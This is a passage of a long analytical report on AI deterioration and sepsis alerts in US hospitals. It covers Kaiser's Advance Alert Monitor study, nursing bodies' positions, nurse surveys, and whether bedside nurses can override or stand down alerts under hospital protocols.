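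Since 2021, the measure has allowed a patient to receive less than the full volume of fluid if a physician or other prescriber documents a reason, such as kidney failure. Adam Hart's dialysis patient in Nevada would seem to qualify. But Hart couldn't have documented the exception himself, so under Medicare's rules, too, a nurse who is right about the fluid needs a prescriber to agree. SEP-1 doesn't require hospitals to discipline nurses who skip a step, and each hospital decides how strictly to enforce its own protocol.

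### What hospitals have said about who decides

Kaiser told KQED in 2024 that its physicians and care teams are "always at the center of decision-making". It said again in February 2026, as it had at the time of the 2024 protest, that AI does not replace human assessment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kaiser workers launch war against AI* (2026). St. Rose Dominican, the Nevada hospital where Hart refused to give the fluids, told Scientific American that AI "supports, not supersedes" its care teams' judgment.

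According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, UC Davis Health told the Wall Street Journal that drawing blood after a sepsis alert is recommended but not required. One of its nurses described the rules differently. The health system said that nurses who feel strongly that a step makes no sense for their patient should use their clinical judgment and contact the physician, and that they would face discipline only for overriding an algorithm in a way "blatantly against standards of care." It said final authority "resides with the human physicians and nurses."

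All of these statements say that people decide, but most don't say which people. A "care team" includes the physician, the charge nurse and the bedside nurse, and the argument at St. Rose was between members of one team. If the charge nurse insists on the protocol and the bedside nurse objects, the hospital's statement is true whoever wins, because a person decided. UC Davis comes closest to naming the nurse, but it still sends the nurse to the physician.

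Outsiders also have little way to check the statements. Kaiser told CalMatters for *Kaiser nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse* (2026) that its tools have human oversight but that, for security and operational reasons, it does not share specifics about internal technology. Those are reasonable grounds for withholding code or network details, but poor grounds for withholding a protocol on what a nurse may decline to do.

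UC Davis told Scientific American that it tested a chest-worn sensor called BioButton alongside its existing monitors and dropped it because its alerts offered no clear advantage. This suggests that at least some hospitals discard tools that fail a trial. Epic, whose sepsis model has drawn much of the criticism, told the magazine that studies in clinical settings had found better outcomes with the model and that a newer version performs even better.

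Some developers go further and argue that alerts can strengthen nurses' authority. A team at Columbia University built CONCERN, a model that estimates risk from how often nurses check a patient and what they write, such as a note that the patient "seems off." Patricia Dykes, who directs patient safety research at Brigham and Women's Hospital, which uses CONCERN, told the Journal that early warning tools can increase nurses' autonomy. This is plausible when an alert supports a nurse whose worry a physician might otherwise dismiss, but the argument applies less well when the alert contradicts the nurse.

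### Kaiser's Advance Alert Monitor

Kaiser's Advance Alert Monitor is the hospitals' best example because nurses review its alerts before anyone on the ward has to respond. An alert fires when a patient's chance of an unplanned transfer to intensive care or death on the ward within 12 hours reaches 8 percent. About eleven of every twelve patients exactly at that threshold would not be expected to deteriorate in that time, so it makes sense for someone to read the chart first. Escobar and colleagues report that, at this threshold, the model produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients and catches 49 percent of the cases it is meant to predict.

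When a remote nurse passes on an alert, that nurse and the hospital's rapid response nurse review the case together. After the bedside assessment, the physician can move the patient to intensive care, request an urgent palliative care consultation, or both. Palliative care aims at comfort and at treatment the patient wants. It matters because some patients who set off alerts are dying and would not choose intensive care.

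*What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done* reports that Kaiser handles about 16,000 alerts a year this way. That is roughly two a day at each of its 21 hospitals. Kaiser Permanente (2020) said the remote review spares bedside staff unnecessary interruptions. The 12-hour warning also leaves people time to think, unlike a sepsis protocol with a three-hour limit.

AHRQ reports that Kaiser assigned the equivalent of 4.2 full-time nurses per hospital to the rapid response role, enough to keep one on duty around the clock if each works 40 hours a week. These nurses have no regular patients. Gabriel Escobar, the lead researcher, told Kaiser Permanente (2022) that the program is "not just a sophisticated statistical model" because it links the estimate to a team of clinicians. This dedicated staffing partly answers the unions' charge that hospitals buy software in place of nurses, although the figure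 doesn't cover staffing on Kaiser's ordinary wards.

The rapid response nurse must assess the patient, consult the physician and document it within three hours of the alert. The remote nurses check the chart afterwards, and AHRQ puts compliance at over 90 percent. The bedside nurse joins the discussion, but no step in the published descriptions requires that nurse's agreement.

### What the outcome study found

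The main evidence for the program is now several years old. Escobar and colleagues studied 19 Kaiser hospitals that switched on the alerts one after another between August 2016 and January 2019. They compared patients who reached the alert threshold at hospitals where the program was running with patients who would have set off an alert at hospitals where it wasn't running yet, including patients from the year before the first launch. The researchers calculated all the scores afterwards from stored records so that every patient was measured the same way.

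Of 548,838 hospital stays on ordinary wards, 43,949 reached the threshold, 15,487 with the program running and 28,462 without it. Within 30 days of the alert, 15.8 percent of patients died when the program was running and 20.4 percent when it was not. After the researchers adjusted for severity of illness, hospital and trends over time, the risk of death was 16 percent lower with the program (95 percent confidence interval, 10 to 22 percent). Admissions to intensive care were 9 percent lower. Mortality among patients who never set off an alert was about the same in both groups, which is evidence against the concern that alerts draw attention away from other patients.

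The researchers estimated that the program avoided 520 deaths a year, with a range of 209 to 831. Kaiser Permanente later wrote that it had prevented an average of 520 deaths a year over the three-and-a-half-year study. That overstates the result, because none of the 19 hospitals had the program for the first year, and the last one started six weeks before the study ended. The estimated 3.8-percentage-point drop in mortality, applied to the 15,487 stays with live alerts, comes to about 590 deaths avoided in total. The yearly figure makes sense as a projection for a system in which every hospital runs the program, as does Kaiser's claim of about 500 lives saved a year.

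The study was not a randomized trial. The three hospitals with the most expected deteriorations started the program first, in random order, and practical considerations decided the order of the other 16. The researchers also could not find out what staff did differently. Vital-sign checks and treatments looked much the same in both groups, and the researchers could not rule out that a broad change in hospital culture, rather than the program, explained the result.

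They also cited less favorable studies. A smaller randomized trial by Kollef and colleagues found shorter stays when staff received automated alerts, but no fewer deaths. Bedoya and colleagues automated the National Early Warning Score and found no reduction in deaths or intensive care admissions, and frontline nurses largely ignored the score. Kaiser's result may therefore be due as much to its remote reviewers and dedicated response nurses as to its model.

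Newer results are mostly similar. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* reports that in a 2024 study at the New York health system, staff who received alerts were 43 percent likelier to escalate a patient's care, and their patients had a significantly lower risk of death. A study published in July 2026 covered 23,132 high-risk patients at the 11 hospitals of RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%*, in-hospital deaths in this group fell from 23.1 to 18.6 percent after the system adopted Epic's Deterioration Index. The share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3 to 37.5 percent, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*,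 rated the evidence "Good," the second level on the publication's scale.

### What an average cannot show about one nurse

None of these studies measured whether a nurse could disagree. A program that lowers deaths by 38 per 1,000 alerted patients may have prevented 38 deaths and caused none, or prevented 45 and caused 7. The average is the same in both cases, but the right to refuse matters most for those seven patients. Kaiser's compliance figure is also ambiguous. Over 90 percent of its rapid response nurses complete the steps, but they may do so because they agree that the patient needs to be seen or because someone checks the chart afterwards.

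The RWJBarnabas design shows that patients can benefit while nurses lose a decision. Its software calls the rapid response team automatically when a patient reaches the highest risk level, whereas Kaiser's remote nurses review alerts first. The automatic call may help patients whose nurses would have hesitated. *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf*, a study of how nurses experience calling these teams, cites research that links late calls to longer stays and higher mortality. But if deaths fell because the software called the team without waiting for a nurse, that result is evidence against leaving the call to nurses alone, and a hospital can't also use it to show that the nurse decides.

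The hospitals' best answer is that a duty to assess a patient is different from a duty to treat one. Kaiser's program requires someone to assess the patient, record the findings and talk to a physician, and the treatment depends on what they conclude. Some nurses at Kaiser's Modesto hospital complain that this takes time, but it leaves clinical judgment in place. The answer is much weaker for a sepsis protocol that goes straight from the alert to a blood draw or a bag of fluid.

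The hospitals' case is strongest when a nurse is worried and no alert has fired, which will happen often with a model that catches 49 percent of cases. The nurse can still call the rapid response team on their own judgment, as nurses could before the software.

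## The professional bodies' case for accountable nurses who help design the tools

The American Nurses Association (ANA), which writes US nurses' code of ethics, agrees with hospitals that the software can help patients, but shares the unions' fear that overreliance will erode nurses' judgment. ANA president Jennifer Mensik Kennedy called the use of AI in health care "vital" in Chief Healthcare Executive's *Nurses and AI*, citing the time nurses could save on documentation. The ANA holds that nurses are accountable for the care they give, whatever the software recommends, and should therefore help choose, test and correct the software. Nurse informaticians, who work on hospitals' record systems, and some of the data scientists who build the models make much the same argument.

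### What the nurse answers for

*ANA Position Statement* (Stokes, 2022) sets out the American Nurses Association's view of AI. The association's board adopted the text, which is still among its *ANA Official Position Statements*. It draws on a line in the code of ethics that holds nurses accountable for their practice "even in instances of system or technology failure." The same line appears in *Provision 4* of the code's 2025 edition.

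This accountability covers decisions not to act as well as decisions to act. A nurse who gives a dialysis patient two liters of fluid because a sepsis alert wrongly called for it is still accountable, as is a nurse who dismisses a correct alert because the last four were false. Under the code, an institution may share the responsibility "in some circumstances", but the ANA does not list them. The code is an ethical standard and does not settle who is legally liable.

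The code also lets nurses refuse assignments and role demands, provided the refusal isn't arbitrary but based on their knowledge, competence and experience and on the risk to the patient. NNU's Bill of Rights protects overrides that are "clinically appropriate" and leaves open who judges that. The ANA doesn't name a judge either, but its test, applied to alerts, would give a reviewer criteria to apply. Adam Hart would pass it, because he could point to a catheter and explain what the fluid might do. A nurse who ignored a sepsis alert only because most such alerts are false would probably fail.

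Stokes also makes nurses who bring AI into their practice responsible for ensuring that it is valid and for evaluating its reliability over time. A single bedside nurse can't do this. An emergency nurse in San Diego received only about 20 alerts a year. If four were correct and sixteen false, those 20 would be too few to show whether the model was getting worse, and the nurse might never learn about the patients it missed. Only a team with the whole hospital's data can do the checking, so the duty makes sense only if nurses sit on that team or see its results. In discussing patients' data, Stokes concedes that many record systems run on trade secrets, which makes "expectations of transparency unrealistic." Some nurses would therefore have to vouch for software they cannot inspect.

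### What the association asks for in return

The professional bodies mostly ask for nurses to take part in decisions about these tools rather than make them. Under Provision 7 of the American Nurses Association (ANA)'s 2025 code of ethics, nurses contribute to decisions about developing and adopting technology, through ethics committees among other routes, and make sure that nursing has a voice when health systems decide. They must also understand how their own charting feeds into alerts. Provision 4 does claim "authority over nursing practice" for nurses, but a hospital can call an alert threshold or a staffing grid a matter of operations, and the ANA does not settle whether these count as nursing practice.

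Nurse informaticians want nurses involved earlier. *A Policy Development for the Effective Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Munanga, 2025), a background paper for the ANA's annual assembly, cites a 2021 consensus by an international group of experts on nursing and AI that nurses must take part at every stage from development to implementation. Munanga also asked delegates whether anyone had notified them that their facility used AI, which suggests that some nurses could not count on being told. The American Academy of Nursing's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* also claims a role for nursing in designing, governing and evaluating AI.

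Participants at the June 2025 assembly demanded more than the committee went on to recommend. According to the American Nurses Association's *Report of the 2025 ANA Professional Policy Committee* (2025), they called for rejecting any AI that undermines safe staffing and for requiring nurse representation in AI governance, including hospitals' partnerships with vendors. There was also a call for "Collaboration Over Resistance". The committee recommended only that the ANA work with stakeholders on guidelines that consider nurses' judgment and their inclusion in governance. The *NLGA Consensus Resolution on Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (2025), which the ANA proposed to the National Lieutenant Governors Association and which followed a month later, was weaker still. Its preamble describes nurse oversight as essential, but its operative clauses only encourage ethical use and support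 training. Neither clause would let a nurse disregard a score or give nurses a role in a hospital's choice of one.

The ANA took a firmer position in 2026. On April 22, it convened nursing leaders from practice, education, research, regulation, industry and policy, who saw risks in overreliance on AI, unclear liability, biased algorithms and badly implemented tools that add to nurses' mental load (American Nurses Association, 2026). According to *ANA Releases Landmark Consensus Report on Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (Pennic, 2026), the group also held that nurses must be the final authority in all care decisions, and that opaque "black box" systems are incompatible with professional accountability. The position on black boxes is hard to reconcile with the 2022 concession. A hospital that adopted this position would have to drop any alert whose supplier refused to explain how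 its score is calculated. Final authority in *all* care decisions would also exceed a nurse's license, because most treatments need a prescriber's order.

The group's five proposed actions were guardrails, a playbook, training, policy advocacy and work with other sectors. None of them requires hospitals to do anything unless the advocacy leads to a law.

### Explaining the alert and asking the nurse

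Nigam Shah, chief data scientist for Stanford Health Care, told Scientific American that institutions often fail to consult nurses when they consider or build AI tools. He had staffed his own team with doctors and no nurses until Stanford's chief nursing officer objected. He now advises asking nurses first and doctors second, and believing the nurse if the two disagree, "because they know what's really happening." His advice is about building tools and does not readily extend to settling a dispute over one patient's sepsis.

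Suchi Saria, who directs a laboratory for machine learning in health care at Johns Hopkins, wants alerts to show the signals that triggered them as well as a score. If an alert lists low blood pressure and a fast heart rate, a nurse who knows that the patient's pressure is always low can discount that reason, and one who doubts the heart rate can measure it again. These explanations restore some of what nurses lost when software replaced paper scoring. San Diego's COMPOSER already writes the main reasons for its alerts into the record, though no explanation can include information that nobody charted.

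Saria argues that staff won't use a tool they don't understand. Mount Sinai lets any employee submit an idea, and a wound-care nurse there proposed a tool that predicts which patients will develop bedsores. Robbie Freeman, a former bedside nurse who is now Mount Sinai's chief digital transformation officer, credits the tool's high adoption partly to that nurse's enthusiasm in training her peers.

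Hospitals therefore have a practical reason to consult nurses, but it differs from the ANA's reason. A hospital that wants adoption needs nurses to respond to the alert, but nurses accountable for the result sometimes need to refuse to follow it. An explanation that only made nurses more willing to comply would help adoption without improving their judgment.

CONCERN, the Columbia model that estimates risk from nurses' checks and notes, comes closer to serving both aims. The American Nurses Foundation, the charitable arm of the American Nurses Association (ANA), offers hospitals a toolkit for the model and complains on the ANA's website that nurses developed very few of the technologies meant to improve care. Because CONCERN's score rises when nurses worry, it is less likely to contradict them, but it probably also adds least when no nurse has noticed anything.

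### What nurses outside NNU's campaign report

The ANA's position assumes that nurses want these tools if they can help shape them, and the largest survey mostly supports that. In March 2024 the American Nurses Foundation and the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 7,200 registered nurses online, all in direct patient care. McKinsey reported that 64 percent wanted more AI tools in their work. When asked about working with AI, 42 percent were hopeful that quality would improve and 23 percent were uncomfortable about what it could mean for patients. Accuracy was among the top three concerns for 61 percent, while *Nurses’ top 10 AI concerns*, in Becker's Hospital Review, lists job losses to automation at 19 percent.

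"AI tools" includes software that drafts notes, so the 64 percent does not measure support for alerts. In McKinsey's *Nurses share promise and pitfalls of AI*, 5,033 of the nurses rated eight uses separately. Diagnosis and clinical decision support, the group that would include alerts, had the highest share of nurses rating it very risky for patients, at 38 percent. Improving productivity had the lowest, at 18 percent. Yet at least 63 percent rated each use very helpful, so many nurses must have thought decision support both helpful and risky.

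In NNU's survey, 60 percent of respondents did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI, according to the Advisory Board (2024). The foundation's question was about tools, so both results can be true even though NNU's sounds far more hostile. The same nurse could want better software and distrust the managers who buy it. The union and the foundation's respondents differ more clearly over jobs, which the union puts at the center of its campaign and most of the respondents left out of their top three concerns.

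McKinsey ran a smaller survey of 521 nurses from February 17 to March 17, 2026, and cautions that it did not intend the results to be fully representative. *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* reports that more than 80 percent said AI can help improve patient care at least somewhat, though only 16 percent thought it could do so significantly. In the same article, McKinsey commends HCA's automated scheduling for matching nurses' skills to patients' needs, but NNU's members at HCA say such software fails to do this.

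One result fits the ANA's position badly. Nursing input into design ranked first among the 2024 answers, at 73 percent, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Top 8 ways to ease nurses' AI fears*. In McKinsey's *Transparency and trust for AI in nursing* (2026), it ranked sixth, at 38 percent, behind data protection and evidence that the tools improve care, each at 54 percent. Percentages also fell for the other leading answers, so the size of the drop may reflect a different sample or question, but the change in rank is harder to explain that way. Nurses in the later survey wanted proof that the tools improve care more than a part in designing them, which is closer to what Castillo asked the Senate for.

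Surveys by other sponsors found less enthusiasm. In the *Survey of Registered Nurses 2025* (2025) by AMN Healthcare, a staffing company, 31 percent of nurses were comfortable with AI in nursing operations, including decision support and workforce prediction, and 40 percent were neither comfortable nor uncomfortable. Estimates of use also vary widely. According to TechTarget's *Less than half of nurses are using AI, despite interest*, 41 percent of the 692 nurses in a worldwide poll by the publisher Elsevier used AI for work. The share in McKinsey's 2026 survey was more than three quarters.

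Few nurses seem to have the role the ANA wants for them. In a survey of 2,240 nurses by Incredible Health, a hiring marketplace, 8 percent said frontline staff help select their employer's AI tools (HLTH, 2026). In *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, 19 percent of respondents believed nurses have meaningful input into such decisions, and 41 percent weren't sure.

### A voice without a veto

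Unions object that a hospital can consult nurses and then do what it had already planned. The University of California's hospitals are a good place to test this objection because their managers make unusually firm promises. Kay Burke, chief nursing informatics officer at UCSF Health, told UC Health that "we don't make top-down decisions when it comes to nursing practices." Ellen Pollack of UCLA said her institution would never introduce AI into patient care without nurses' input. At UC San Diego, Maranda Bradshaw sits on a committee that reviews whether each proposed use of AI is appropriate, accurate, safe and fair.

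UC Davis, part of the same system, introduced the BioButton, the chest-worn sensor it later dropped, in its bone marrow transplant unit in 2023. Beforehand, Melissa Beebe, a nurse there and a CNA representative, requested a formal discussion, as the union's contract allowed. The nurses asked how the device would work on different body types and how quickly they would have to respond to alerts. Beebe told Scientific American that leadership had few clear answers. Nurses heard instead that the device could help detect hemorrhagic stroke, or bleeding in the brain, a particular risk for their patients. She objected that heart rate, temperature and breathing change late in such a stroke. The early signs include slurred speech and difficulty rousing the patient, which the sensor didn't measure.

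The hospital went ahead with a pilot that lasted about a year, and Beebe says she often followed alarms that led nowhere. She says the patients who might have benefited were the sickest, and nurses caught their problems much faster than the sensor did.

A veto would have spared the unit a year of vague alerts. But the hospital would then have had only its nurses' prediction, with no trial to test it, and nurses will sometimes be wrong about a new device. Stronger consultation could have let the nurses help decide what the trial had to show and when it should stop. The ANA's general request for a voice doesn't guarantee nurses even that role.

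It also matters which nurses get a say. The ANA's 2026 meeting brought together leaders, and McKinsey describes Mayo Clinic as requiring "nursing leadership approval" for its generative AI. A chief nursing officer is part of management and doesn't answer alerts at the bedside. A hospital could satisfy much of what the ANA asks by putting a chief nursing officer on a committee, without giving any bedside nurse a vote. A committee seat also doesn't give nurses who override AI the protection from discipline that NNU wants for them. The ANA's code holds nurses accountable for that choice, but it can't stop a hospital from firing them for it.

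### The price of asking

Employers can object that wide consultation delays useful tools. The American Hospital Association made a related argument in February, when it urged the federal health department to remove barriers to developing and deploying AI (AHA, 2026). However, it was objecting to regulation, not to nurses' committees.

Like NNU's demand for proof, consultation could lead to deaths by delaying a useful tool. If a new tool saved as many lives as Kaiser claims its alerts do, about two a month per hospital, three months of consultation at one hospital would mean about six more deaths. A hospital would need a good reason to accept those deaths if the tool had already been shown to work on similar patients.

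The estimate assumes that the tool would have worked without the consultation. Frontline nurses largely ignored the automated score that Bedoya and colleagues studied. If three months of consultation leads nurses to use an alert they would otherwise have ignored, the hospital hasn't lost that time.

Consulting nurses can also be quick. McKinsey reports that frontline nurses led Mercy Health's introduction of an AI care plan, which reached 85 percent adoption across the system within 30 days, though that presumably excludes the time those nurses spent preparing it. The tool also cut the time nurses spent on end-of-shift notes by 83 percent, which makes it easier to welcome than an alert that adds blood draws.

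## Whether a nurse can override an alert or a risk score

A nurse who thinks a blood draw prompted by an alert is pointless has to decide within minutes whether to do it anyway, even if the hospital consulted nurses carefully beforehand. Hospitals say nurses can use their judgment, but nurses in NNU's campaign say they often can't, or can only with a physician's permission. The public evidence is thin, consisting mostly of the union's surveys, two nurses' accounts, each about a single patient, and the policies that some hospitals have put online.

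### What the union asked its members

National Nurses United (NNU) ran its main survey from January 18 to March 4, 2024, and published the results that May. More than 2,300 registered nurses and NNU members responded. Half of the published percentages cover only nurses whose employers used a certain kind of tool, so interpreting each figure requires knowing which nurses it covers.

| Nurses the figure describes | What they reported | Share |
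|---|---|---|
| All respondents | Did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI | 60% |
| All respondents | Employer had brought in new devices, gadgets and EHR changes in the past year | 40% |
| All respondents | Employer uses algorithms on EHR data to set acuity and predict nursing hours | 50% |
| Those whose employer does so | Their own assessment doesn't match the computer's acuity measurement | 69% |
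| All respondents | A computer generates their hand-offs with the help of AI | About 12% |
| Those with automated hand-offs | The reports don't match their own assessment | 48% |
| Those in facilities whose devices capture images and sound | Cannot change the software's ratings, such as pain scores and wound assessments | 29% |
| Those in facilities that score patients' likely outcome, risk of complications or progress toward discharge | Cannot modify the score to reflect their judgment | 40% |

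Only the last two rows concern a nurse's power over the output, and they describe different facilities. The union did not publish how many respondents worked in each kind of facility, so readers cannot convert the figures into shares of everyone surveyed. The 40 percent who couldn't modify predictive scores would be 20 percent of the whole sample if half of the respondents worked with such scores, and 10 percent if a quarter did.

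Both questions are also about editing, which is only one way to override. San Diego's emergency nurses would probably count as unable to modify a score, although they can silence the alert. Conversely, a nurse might be able to correct a score and still have to carry out the blood test it has already triggered.

An earlier NNU survey, reported by Becker's Hospital Review, addressed the disputed question more directly. Of 1,042 registered nurses, 24 percent (about 250) said AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were against patients' interests. Among those nurses, 17 percent said they were permitted to override the algorithm. About 65 percent, or roughly 16 percent of all respondents, could not override it on their own authority, with 31 percent saying they weren't permitted to and 34 percent saying they needed permission from a physician or supervisor.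 The remaining 18 percent are unaccounted for. The question combined care with staffing, so some of these nurses may have been objecting to a schedule.

### What a self-selected sample can show

The 2,300 respondents were about 1 percent of the nearly 225,000 nurses NNU represents. The union could reach them and they chose to answer, and nurses with a complaint are probably more likely to answer a survey about AI than nurses without one. For example, if 18 percent of nurses who work with predictive scores cannot modify them, and these nurses are three times as likely to respond as the others, the survey result would be 40 percent. A random sample of 2,300 would have a margin of error of about two percentage points, but that margin does not apply here because the error comes from which nurses answered.

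Several replies may also come from the same hospital, where nurses use the same software under the same rules, so 200 complaints could describe conditions at 200 hospitals or at ten.

Still, the survey is good evidence that some nurses are prevented from changing a score, though it can't show how common the restriction is. A great many answers would have to be mistaken or dishonest for no American hospital to have this restriction, and Asante's notice about the "inability to override scores" confirms that at least one health system did. Some respondents may have misunderstood their hospital's rules, but even those answers count against the hospital, because nurses can't use a right they don't know they have.

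### How the figures changed in the retelling

The union's own magazine was among the first to leave out which group of nurses the percentages described. Hwang reported that 29 percent of nurses "could not override the system" when they disagreed with the AI software. This turned a figure about pain and wound ratings at facilities with particular devices into one about overriding AI in general. Healthcare Brew's *Why nurses are protesting AI* gave the 40 percent as a share of all respondents, which would be about 920 nurses, a number the union never claimed.

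The largest distortion comes from a commentary on the American Nurse Journal's website. In *AI is making nurses second-guess their expertise*, Nogueira and Gleason cite the survey of 2,300 nurses and write that "most can't override the algorithm." No figure in that survey supports "most." The highest is 40 percent, and it applies only to nurses whose facilities use predictive scores. The claim would be closer to true for the 250 nurses in the earlier survey, if needing permission counts as being unable. Nogueira and Gleason also write that 61 percent of the nurses McKinsey surveyed can't trust what AI suggests, but that is the share who named accuracy among their top three concerns. Both work at the Johns Hopkins School of Nursing, which may lead readers to trust the numbers, although according to the site the piece has not been peer reviewed.

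Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses call for pause on healthcare AI* correctly stated which group each percentage applied to and made only one small error, giving 49 percent instead of 48 for mismatched hand-offs.

### Beebe's blood draw

Melissa Beebe, the UC Davis nurse and union representative who questioned the BioButton, told the Wall Street Journal about a conflict over a sepsis alert, and Becker's Hospital Review retold it. The following account is hers.

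An oncology nurse received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis. She was sure the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not accounted for his leukemia. That error is plausible, because leukemia disturbs the white blood cell count, and an abnormal count is a standard sign of sepsis. She said hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol once the software flagged a patient. To override it, she would have needed a physician's approval, and she could have faced discipline if she was wrong. So she drew his blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his bill. The test came back negative.

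"I can't know why. I just have to do it," she told the Journal. She said she felt moral distress because she knew the right thing to do but couldn't do it.

UC Davis says the blood draw is only recommended, but that a nurse who doubts the alert should still contact the physician. If the physician doesn't answer for an hour, the nurse has to draw the blood in the meantime by Beebe's account, but may wait by the hospital's. The written protocol would show which is right, but the published accounts don't quote it. Later coverage left out the disagreement. Healthcare Brew, for example, reported the need for a doctor's approval but not the hospital's reply.

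The negative test supports Beebe less than it seems to. If only one sepsis alert in five is correct, most follow-up tests will be negative even when the policy works as intended. Leukemia patients are also especially prone to dangerous infections, so a physician who shared her doubts might still have wanted the test. But she mainly objected to having no say, and that objection would still apply if the test had been positive.

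### Hart's refusal

By his account in Scientific American, nurse Adam Hart refused to give an elderly dialysis patient the fluids required by a sepsis protocol because he thought they could seriously injure her. The sepsis alert had appeared while he was still listening to the ambulance report, before he had examined her. When he found her catheter and explained the danger, the charge nurse cited the alert and told him to give the fluids anyway. They were still arguing when a physician overheard them and stepped in.

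An earlier Associated Press version, published in Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), gives the same account of the alert, the patient's dialysis and the charge nurse's insistence, but a different ending. In that version, the patient received a slow infusion of fluids, whereas in Scientific American the physician ordered dopamine instead of fluids. Both may describe the same treatment, since nurses give dopamine as a slow drip that contains a little fluid. If they don't, the difference matters, because a slow infusion would mean that she did need fluid, but less of it and more slowly.

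The hospital said it could not comment on a specific case. Nobody has published the charge nurse's side, and Hart gave no date beyond "a few years ago." The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026), an entry in a public register of harms linked to AI, words every claim as reported or purported and relies only on the Scientific American article, so it does not independently confirm the account.

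Beebe thought her patient didn't have sepsis, while Hart objected to giving his patient fluids. It isn't clear from either article whether Hart's patient had sepsis, but his reasoning would hold even if she did. A more accurate alert would have helped Beebe's patient but might not have changed anything for Hart's.

The software did not make the final decision in either account, although Nogueira and Gleason say it does. Beebe says a hospital rule stopped her, and Hart was arguing with a colleague. Still, if no physician had been within earshot, Hart would have had to find one to order another treatment while his patient's blood pressure stayed dangerously low.

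### Why it is easier to start than to stop

Beebe felt unable to skip a blood test without a physician's approval, but she had raised the alarm about other patients without an alert. She told Hwang, "I've sent people to ICU and that thing never went off," referring to the sepsis software. A physician still has to agree to a transfer, but a worried nurse can start the process alone. She often needs someone else's consent to stop a process that the software has started, and the protocol may continue while she tries to get it.

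When a protocol authorizes a test in advance, the order exists as soon as the alert fires. A nurse can decline to carry it out, but cancelling it usually takes a prescriber. The University of Toledo's *Sepsis Alert Lactate, Standing Order* (2026) calls for a cancellation order if a physician or other provider does not want the patient to have the lactate test. Under an earlier version of the policy, the nurse messaged the provider to say that the test had been sent. The test goes ahead unless a provider objects, and the nurse's doubts have no formal role in the process.

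Other US policies give nurses as much freedom to raise an alarm. *Code Sepsis*, a policy of Henry Ford Health in Michigan, lets any treating clinician or registered nurse activate a sepsis emergency "at any time" when concerned. The nurse may act on an alert from Epic, a drop in blood pressure or signs of organ dysfunction. Crouse Health's *Sepsis Policy* (2023), from a hospital in Syracuse, New York, requires staff to contact the attending physician immediately to discuss starting the sepsis protocol, whether they are responding to an alert or to their own findings.

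The same texts give less support to a nurse who thinks the alert is wrong. At Crouse, she can tell the physician why she disagrees, but the policy gives her no obvious way to skip that conversation. She might argue that the policy doesn't cover a patient in whom she suspects no infection, since it applies only to patients with a "suspicion of infection." Northern Light Health's *Possible Adult Sepsis Alerts* (2025), a guide for ward nurses in Maine, tells a nurse who receives an alert to notify the provider "to receive direction on patient care" and to document having done so. That wording suggests that the alert is more than advice, although it doesn't require her to treat anyone.

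A nurse who raises an alarm may not be able to start treatment. Munson Healthcare's *Sepsis for ED and Hospital Nurses* (2024) says that only providers can place the orders in its sepsis treatment set, so a nurse there who is certain that a patient has sepsis must still persuade a provider before treatment starts. The guide also says that the record marks a sepsis alert as dismissed when the provider opens the patient's chart from it, whatever the provider then concludes.

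Some hospitals let nurses stand down an alert alone. San Diego does, and Ochsner does until a nurse has answered yes to all three screening questions. The asymmetry is therefore common in these policies but not universal, and the few documents available online are too small a sample to show how common it is.

Software can also spare nurses from following a protocol. According to the University of California, every emergency patient once went through a labor-intensive sepsis routine of repeated checks and fluids, and an AI model now helps staff exclude those who aren't seriously at risk. This freed nurses there from some unnecessary work, though the change came from the model's assessment.

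### When the extra consent is worth having

Hospitals have a good reason to make it harder for nurses to stop the response to an alert than to start it, because a wrongly dismissed alert can lead to a death, which is worse than the staff time lost to a needless call. Whether this difference justifies a particular rule depends on how likely the patient is to have sepsis and how much harm the next step could do.

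If *p* is the chance of sepsis, *M* the harm of missing a real case, and *C* the harm of an unneeded step, then standing down is better on average only if (1 − *p*) × *C* is greater than *p* × *M*, or equivalently if *C*/*M* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). If one alert in five is correct, *p* is 0.2, and the unneeded step would have to be more than a quarter as harmful as missing sepsis. A blood draw is far less harmful than that. If a nurse knows something about the patient that lowers the chance to 2 percent, the step needs to be only about one-fiftieth as harmful as a missed case. That is still a lot of harm to expect from a blood draw, though it is more plausible for a cancer patient in whom any puncture might cause an infection.

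On these figures, a hospital could reasonably ask Beebe to draw the blood even if she was probably right. The calculation is very different for giving two liters of fluid to a patient with failing kidneys, because the treatment might be nearly as dangerous as untreated sepsis. A protocol that requires the same consent to skip a lactate test as to withhold the fluids doesn't account for this difference in risk.

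The calculation also leaves out the time it takes to get the physician's consent. If the physician answers in two minutes, the hospital gets a second opinion with little delay. If the physician is busy with a cardiac arrest, a nurse may reasonably decide that drawing the blood is quicker than asking permission to skip it, and follow the protocol.

### The same pattern without AI

Britain offers a useful comparison because its best-known warning score is calculated by arithmetic and doesn't learn from data. Staff in the National Health Service (NHS) use NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score. Wells and Park left scoring tools of this kind out of their inventory of AI in nursing because experts fix the points in advance. If nurses also need consent to stand down a NEWS2 alert, then AI isn't the source of the asymmetry.

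Family Nursing & Home Care's *NEWS2 Policy* (2022), from a community nursing service in Jersey, calls the score an aid to decisions and "not a barrier or alternative to skilled clinical judgement." East London NHS Foundation Trust (2026) has staff use NEWS2 and a similar tool alongside their professional judgment. In principle, both policies support a nurse who is worried about a patient despite a low score.

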